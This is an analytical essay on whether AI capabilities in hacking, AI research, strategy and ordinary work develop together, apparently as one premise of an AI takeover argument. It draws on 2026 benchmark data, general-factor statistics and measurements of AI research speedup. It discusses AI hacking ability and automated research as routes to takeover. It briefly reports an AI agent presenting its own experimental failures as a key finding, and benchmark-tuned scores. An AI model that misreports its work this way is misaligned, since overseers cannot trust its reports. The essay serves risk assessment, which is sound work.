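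Greenblatt ranks tasks in three levels by how easily they can be checked. The first level is software tasks that both the developers and the AI itself can check easily. The second is tasks that developers can score during training but the AI can't easily check while it works, and the third is tasks that are hard for anyone to check. AI seems to do far better at the first level than at the second, with a much smaller gap between the second and third. If this is right, the AI's ability to correct itself as it works matters more than how easily developers can train it.

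All long jobs require noticing errors, but how well an AI does this depends on how visible the errors are, so it could gain some skills before others. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the AI makes a mistake at 1% of steps in every kind of work. It repairs nine in ten mistakes in code, where tests expose them, but only three in ten in a business plan, where nothing visibly breaks. It then has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps of programming but only about 99 steps of planning.

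Greenblatt estimated the size of the real gap using the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. By early 2026 it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and Greenblatt thought that well over 100 times was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon was only a half to a third of the METR figure. These estimates imply that the same AI could handle some software tasks 40 to 60 times as long as the typical tasks of the company that built it.

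These are one researcher's estimates, based on demonstrations and private trials. In one set of trials, Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that would each have taken a person between 3 and 30 years. Working almost entirely alone, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to verify, they made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the research task was to improve something that people had already optimized well. But the agents also spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

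A drawback of checks is that AI may become good only at what they measure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined the work of early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use as it stood, because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was badly written. Greenblatt's much more capable agents also wrote low-quality code in the two large projects, although later changes to the setup would probably have improved it.

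A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposed a different explanation for the long horizons, which is that these projects are easy to divide up. A huge team could finish one even if each member knew little about the rest of the project and stayed only a few days to fix a failing test. If the AI's horizon is measured by how long each worker would need to stay, it might be a few days or a week instead of months or years. The commenter expected such a team to produce the same flaws as the AI does, including code that is hard to maintain and mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover.

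Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that even a one-week horizon of this kind could speed up AI research a lot, since AI can supply so much labor. AI may also become unusually good at working in pieces, because it can absorb project notes very quickly. The commenter's explanation is the less favorable one for the joint-arrival premise, because it implies that the AI's success on huge projects is little evidence of how it would do on work that can't be divided, however much training it gets.

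Greenblatt thought the skill lagging most was judgment, by which he meant making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, such as choosing which of two promising results to follow up. In early 2026, AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to act on its own, and good judgment in one field didn't carry over well to others. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that judgment comes either from reinforcement learning in the same field or from pretraining, which was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. But he expected that progress in pretraining might speed up in 2026, in which case judgment could improve rapidly in every field at once.

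### Which of the three jobs verification favors

The results of much hacking are easy to check. An attacker usually knows at once whether a program has crashed or a password has worked, and developers can build any number of practice networks for a model to attack. The search for weaknesses is also easy to divide, because different workers can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. Greenblatt found AI "quite good at autonomous cyber", though he attributed this partly to how much models know about the subject. Some parts of hacking, such as staying hidden, give poorer feedback. An intruder can't tell whether silence means nobody has noticed or the defenders are watching, and one clumsy attempt may end the operation.

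Some AI research is easy to verify, such as writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and running small experiments that a cheap benchmark can score. But a great deal of research at AI companies depends on expensive training runs, or on judgment in choosing ideas and interpreting results. Greenblatt expects that if AI became excellent at only the easy-to-verify work, research would speed up moderately before the rest of the work limited it. The speedup could be larger, because a lot of progress comes from fairly unexciting research that fast engineers with mediocre judgment could do. If AI became superhuman enough at the easy-to-verify work, it might even get around the need for expensive experiments by running vast numbers of small ones.

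Verification helps very little with strategy, because wars and struggles for power are rare, take years, and can't be rerun with a different plan. A bad plan can succeed by luck. Developers can train an AI on war games and simulated markets, which give quick scores, but those scores are only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how people behave. A grand strategy is also hard to divide among workers who know little about the whole.

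Much ordinary work is also hard to check, including much of teaching, management and care. On Greenblatt's account, AI should therefore become good at hacking and some AI research before it can do many common jobs, and good at strategy late. The prediction about strategy is the least certain, because people also learn strategy from poor feedback. Generals and presidents see only a few cases and can't rerun their decisions, so the people an AI would have to outplan may be further from perfect at strategy than engineers are at writing code.

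## What correlations between test scores show

Theories of learning can make it sound likely either that AI skills develop together or that they develop separately, so test scores are a useful check. If the skills develop together, a model that beats its rivals on one test should beat them on most others. Researchers have looked for this pattern with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

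The most common method is principal component analysis. It starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each test, rescaled so that every test counts equally. Each principal component gives every test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, which produces one number per model. The first component uses the weights that make those numbers differ as much as possible between models. Its share of the variance is the fraction of the table's total variation that those numbers capture. The second component does the same for the variation that remains, and so on.

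A large first component mostly means that the tests correlate strongly with one another. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. For twelve tests, that is about 8% if r is 0 and about 75% if r is 0.73. Researchers call a single dimension that accounts for this much of the variation a general factor. The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the tests correlate, so finding a general factor doesn't explain where it comes from.

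### Models that do well on one test do well on most

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, for example 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a programming test and 0.25 for very hard mathematics problems. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

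The second component is barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gives high weights to tests in which an agent does office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper's title includes the word "Claudiness".

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks two at a time, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

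People show the same pattern, but less strongly. Scores on two mental tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73. They used factor analysis, a related method that excludes variation specific to each test, and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four further groups of skills but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

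Part of this difference from people has ordinary causes. AI tests often contain hundreds of questions and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less noise than people's. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which a full set of human tests would include. On the shorter AI tests alone, the average correlation falls to 0.63, not far above the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac give for people on purely verbal tests.

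Newer models show a general factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant evidence for premise 3 because 4 of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval and tests of agents that use software tools. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, from a leaderboard captured in July 2026. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the paid-work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

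Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven tests. The simple average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Three factors accounted for 81%, though that advantage disappeared under some prediction methods. Benchmark scores for office work and academic questions therefore seem to depend on much the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if Zhu had predicted each economic benchmark without using the other three.

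### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as developers specialized. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the comparison over time uses only four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

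| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks all skills rose together in 2023 because every company was improving its models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later and improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts.

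The drop to 64% is weak evidence because it rests on only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a significance test. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then. When every model scores about 95%, the differences between them are largely noise, which lowers correlations even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before. Zhu's much larger sample, with newer and harder tests, shows little sign that the general factor is disappearing.

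Krakauer also reports that once the first component is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative and the average is −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but removing the component would produce about the same average by itself. Subtracting a shared average from five tests leaves scores that add up to roughly zero, so some tests must move against others. With equal weights and equal leftover variation, the average correlation would have to be −0.25.

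### How skills can correlate and still arrive years apart

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and this creates correlations even between unrelated skills. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age. A fairer test is whether models that are unusually good at one thing *for their release date* are also unusually good at others.

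Removing the time trend shrinks the general factor but does not eliminate it. In Krakauer's set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common falls from 74.5% to 59.6%. That change is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points.

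The correlation that remains may partly reflect how much companies spend on each model. Companies often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, and the large one is better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the leading dimension as largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, Kearns found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

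Even without these problems, a high correlation between skills would not establish that AI will acquire them at the same time. As in the toy model, correlations show how closely skills are linked but don't show how hard each job is. Suppose AI's skill at strategy always trailed its skill at bookkeeping by ten years. Each new model would be better at both than the last, so the two skills would correlate almost perfectly, yet AI would be able to keep accounts ten years before it could plan a campaign.

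Correlations between test scores can also exaggerate how closely skills are linked, because the AI models in these studies range from very weak to very strong. In the toy model, if general ability has a standard deviation of 3 across the AI models compared, a link as weak as λ = 0.5 produces a correlation of 0.75 between two jobs, which is about what researchers observe.

Developers also train for the tests. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, divides the apparent gains into four parts: real general improvement, test material leaking into training data, training aimed at benchmarks, and training on a few popular tasks. Its low-confidence guess is that each accounts for a quarter. If a company trains for twenty benchmarks at once, its scores on all twenty will rise together even if no skill helps another.

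The choice of tests matters too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmarks and models develop together, because designers want tests that separate the current models. It also argues that a combined capability score, much like an IQ score, can usually show which of two models is ahead, but that the size of the gap depends on the statistical assumptions behind the scale. So nobody can use such a score to work out how much more AI must improve before it is good at strategy.

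Most of these studies also don't test the skills in question. Ilić and Gignac's tests included some questions about computer security, mixed in with marketing and general facts, but nothing closer to hacking. Zhu's benchmarks cover knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions and paid work, but not strategy against an opponent. A skill outside the usual set might depend on something else. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests covering six fields, found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models, and that this factor remained after the analysis removed differences in reasoning ability. Strategy could also have a partly separate factor, which the existing studies would not have detected.

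### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds, introduced above, offer competing explanations of the general factor. In the deep world, it reflects one underlying ability. In the contingent world, developers train each skill separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models with many skills and developers pay to train them all.

Benchmark scores therefore look much the same in both worlds. AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo could play only Go, while early language models, trained just to predict text, beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

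Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries is also evidence for it, since they would have less reason to buy these tasks if general training were enough. But the tasks might themselves produce skills that transfer widely, so the spending isn't conclusive.

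Epoch AI suggests telling the two apart by checking whether models with high general scores also do well at an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. But outsiders don't know what companies put in their training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, which could make AI look more uneven than it is.

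A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on different kinds of work and test every copy on all of them. If practice at accounting improved hacking about as much as practice at programming did, that would be strong evidence for a shared underlying ability. The experiment would also have to be large, because a little transfer between two small training runs wouldn't show how much transfer is possible.

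Premise 3 is fairly safe in the deep world, apart from differences in difficulty between jobs. In the contingent world, it depends on what developers pay for. The real world is probably somewhere between the two. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from training on neighboring skills, which is more transfer than a purely contingent world allows, but Claudiness suggests there is less transfer than a purely deep world would produce.

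### Unevenness measured against people

AI models' scores on science questions and simple puzzles could correlate perfectly even if every model were very good at the science and very bad at the puzzles. Researchers need to compare AI with people to see this unevenness. Most people score close to 100% on some abstract puzzles that many models have struggled with. On graduate-level science questions, the same people do about as well as guessing and the models do very well, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

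Newer statistical models therefore use several scales and include people as test-takers. A four-scale model from the end of August 2026 put the best AI above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. On long tasks done by agents, AI was about level with skilled generalists, and on abstract puzzles it had probably passed the average person but was still behind experts. These placements are uncertain because only 6% of the table of scores was filled in. The analysis needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and even then four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

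Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to reduce unevenness to one number. For each test, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation among people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues cap the values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

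J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tests and z̄ is the model's average z-score. An index of 0 means the model has the same z-score relative to people on every test, so a model that did equally badly on every test would count as perfectly smooth.

The example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20 on AIME, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or about 1.50.

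| Model | z, mathematics | z, puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these figures, the next Gemini was both more capable and less jagged than the one before. But the index is based on only two tests, and a different second test could have reversed the trend, so it can't show that AI in general is becoming less jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

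The ceilings of the two tests also lower the index. AIME has 15 questions, so no model can get a z-score above 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. Any model with full marks on both would therefore have an index of 0.47, however uneven it was at everything else. The two tests also compare models with different groups of people. Those who sit AIME are strong mathematics students, and a comparison with the general public would make the model's lead in mathematics look larger.

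The takeover argument depends more on which skills a model is strongest in than on how uneven its skills are overall. A model could have the same index whether its best skill was hacking or translation. The index would be more informative if researchers calculated it for whole occupations and updated it with each new model, but Morris and colleagues left those measurements to later work.

### How quickly a weak spot can close

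For years, abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI were a standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task was solved by at least two people with no special training. By December 2025, the highest score that ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. By November 2026, the best score was 95.8%.

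Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect even faster. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

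| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

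The jump to GPT-6 is partly due to a change in the testing setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the alternative one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% uses scores from different setups.

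Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the alternative setup with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. A large part of the remaining weakness was therefore in how the system kept track of what it had learned, which engineers could fix without training a new model.

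There is some dispute about how much such gains reflect general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of tasks resembling the first two ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' code for colors in its reasoning, although the instructions didn't mention the code or name the test. On ARC-AGI-3, the gains seem more likely to reflect real skill at unfamiliar games. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it invented a compact notation for tracking each game's rules. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's earlier lead to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

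The weaker models in the table are evidence against the simplest form of the deep explanation. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The testing setup may account for some of that difference. But the same designers made both tests to measure reasoning about new problems, and a good score on one did not reliably predict a good score on the other. Predicting a model's skill at military strategy from its skill at office work requires generalizing much further.

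For the premise that AI's abilities will arrive together, the speed of progress matters at least as much as its unevenness. A gap that looked fundamental in March had closed for the leading models by September, so a list of what AI can't do may be out of date within a year. If other gaps close as fast, AI could gain most skills within a short period even if its abilities were very uneven throughout.

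But these games are unusually favorable to AI. They have fixed rules, respond the same way every time and end with a clear win, so they are easy to practice on and to check. ARC Prize itself says that the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. In July 2026, the month the best ARC-AGI-3 score reached 30%, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from their mistakes when they repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers.

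## How AI performs at AI research, hacking and ordinary paid work

Games and puzzles only indirectly measure the skills that the takeover argument is about. Researchers can test premise 3 more directly by trying the same generation of models on ordinary paid work, AI research and hacking, and by late 2026 they had measured performance on all three.

As with other benchmarks, one set of tasks may be easier than another, so it is more useful to compare AI with people who do each kind of work for a living.

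### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can finish a real freelance project to a standard that a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the work that a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

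The table's scores up to July 2026 come from Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. The November scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model.

| Published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
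| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The index has 240 projects, so Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about one project. Fable 5.2's score equals 99 projects, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance.

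Better models explain only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also tested the July models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. The latest jump may also be partly due to the choice of projects. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware and motion, and those fields overlap heavily with the projects in the index. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was much smaller, from 61.5% to 66.1%.

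Freelance projects are also an unusual kind of paid work. The client has already decided what they want and written a brief, and the job ends with a set of files. Very little management, teaching, sales or care work is like that. A score of 41.3% is far from perfect, and even an AI with a perfect score would still be some way from satisfying the remote-work reading of premise 1.

### One research group's own work

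Epoch AI set a stricter standard by testing AI on work that its own employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely give the task to the model.

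In October 2026 the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

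An AI can score 82% and still fail completely, because one serious mistake is enough to spoil a piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read. Someone at Epoch would have had to find and fix these problems, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

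AI failed every task in Epoch's test, but this result understates AI's abilities because Epoch removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step.

This selection probably explains some of the gap between the two tests. If Fable 5.2 had a 41.3% chance of passing each of 11 tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time (0.587¹¹). The tests also set different standards. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to match one freelancer's finished work, whereas at Epoch it has to satisfy colleagues who know exactly what they need.

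At Epoch, AI did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Both tests suggest that AI could not yet replace the people who normally do the work. On this evidence, premise 1 was not yet true in November 2026, at least when read as a claim about remote work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies report that AI does a large share of their research work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

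Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. A company can write five times as much code without making more discoveries, and the 26% that AI can do alone may be the easiest part. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, also mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The closest outside look at the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa's summary in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,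 but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which may make the speedup look bigger.

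METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the increase, and estimated subjectively that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace doubled, that would mean it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. However, one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff as a whole had no consensus.

Anthropic's employees felt a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the two figures don't have to conflict. Suppose that a share p of the time between one model and the next goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and that the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. Then

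speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

This equals 2 when p is about 0.55. At that value, even an infinitely fast assistant would raise the speedup only to 2.2, because the remaining 45% of the time would remain unchanged. Companies can rearrange their work to avoid some of the waiting, so the limit is less strict than the formula suggests.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But, awkwardly for Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning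 threshold for automated research.

The size of the effect surprised people who study the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Mowshowitz adds that the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then went on at its old pace. One could still argue this from the public models alone.

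### What OpenAI's pretraining data add

OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of pᵢ, then over N fragments

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

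*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

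OpenAI's chief scientist thinks this measure reflects the source of AI's other skills. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from pretraining, a much simpler process. If so, faster progress in pretraining should improve AI at many kinds of work at once, as the joint-arrival premise requires. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the data don't show whether AI got better at predicting legal or military writing as quickly.

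The acceleration may also have little to do with AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI fixed a two-year problem with scaling up pretraining around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. The post treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly right. Catching up in this way would produce the same bend in the curve, but the acceleration would then fade.

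Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Broader measures of ability don't show the same sudden change. METR's tentative explanation for this gap, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss data are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but only weak evidence of why it did or how much other skills will improve with it.

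### Engineering and choosing what to study

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, but research also requires someone to decide which tasks are worth specifying. METR tested this ability more directly in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new tests for AI systems, which is what METR's own researchers do. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

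Epoch's results on research tasks look similar. The models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious handicap for automated research, because a common way to get good results from a mediocre researcher is to produce many attempts and keep the best, which works only if the judge can recognize the best one.

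But AI sometimes shows good research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. AI has also found better solutions than experts to a problem in AI safety research. Choosing between options that someone else has listed may be much easier than coming up with a good one, which would explain how AI could have these successes despite the failures at METR and Epoch.

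Fast engineering can make up for some of the missing judgment. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that the coding for a new idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, the staff now try far more ideas. If one idea in twenty works, a team that tests ten times as many will find ten times as many that work, even if its judgment hasn't improved. This helps less when each test needs an expensive training run.

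For now, most of the speedup comes from AI helping human researchers, although staff at Anthropic described early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. The difference matters for premise 3 because an AI that speeds up a human team can make more dangerous AI arrive sooner, but it can't carry on the research without people as long as they choose the direction. Those people could also notice if something goes wrong.

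### Hacking

Hacking is the job at which AI compares best with professionals. Claude Mythos Preview could already attack vulnerable networks in spring 2026, and later models are considerably stronger. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking test, so that test can't measure further improvement.

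These scores come from the developers, and Anthropic's table includes no human scores. On CyScenarioBench, models from different companies attempt different tasks, so the result for Mythos 5.2 can't be compared with the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. A model might also do well at finding known flaws partly because it has read about them.

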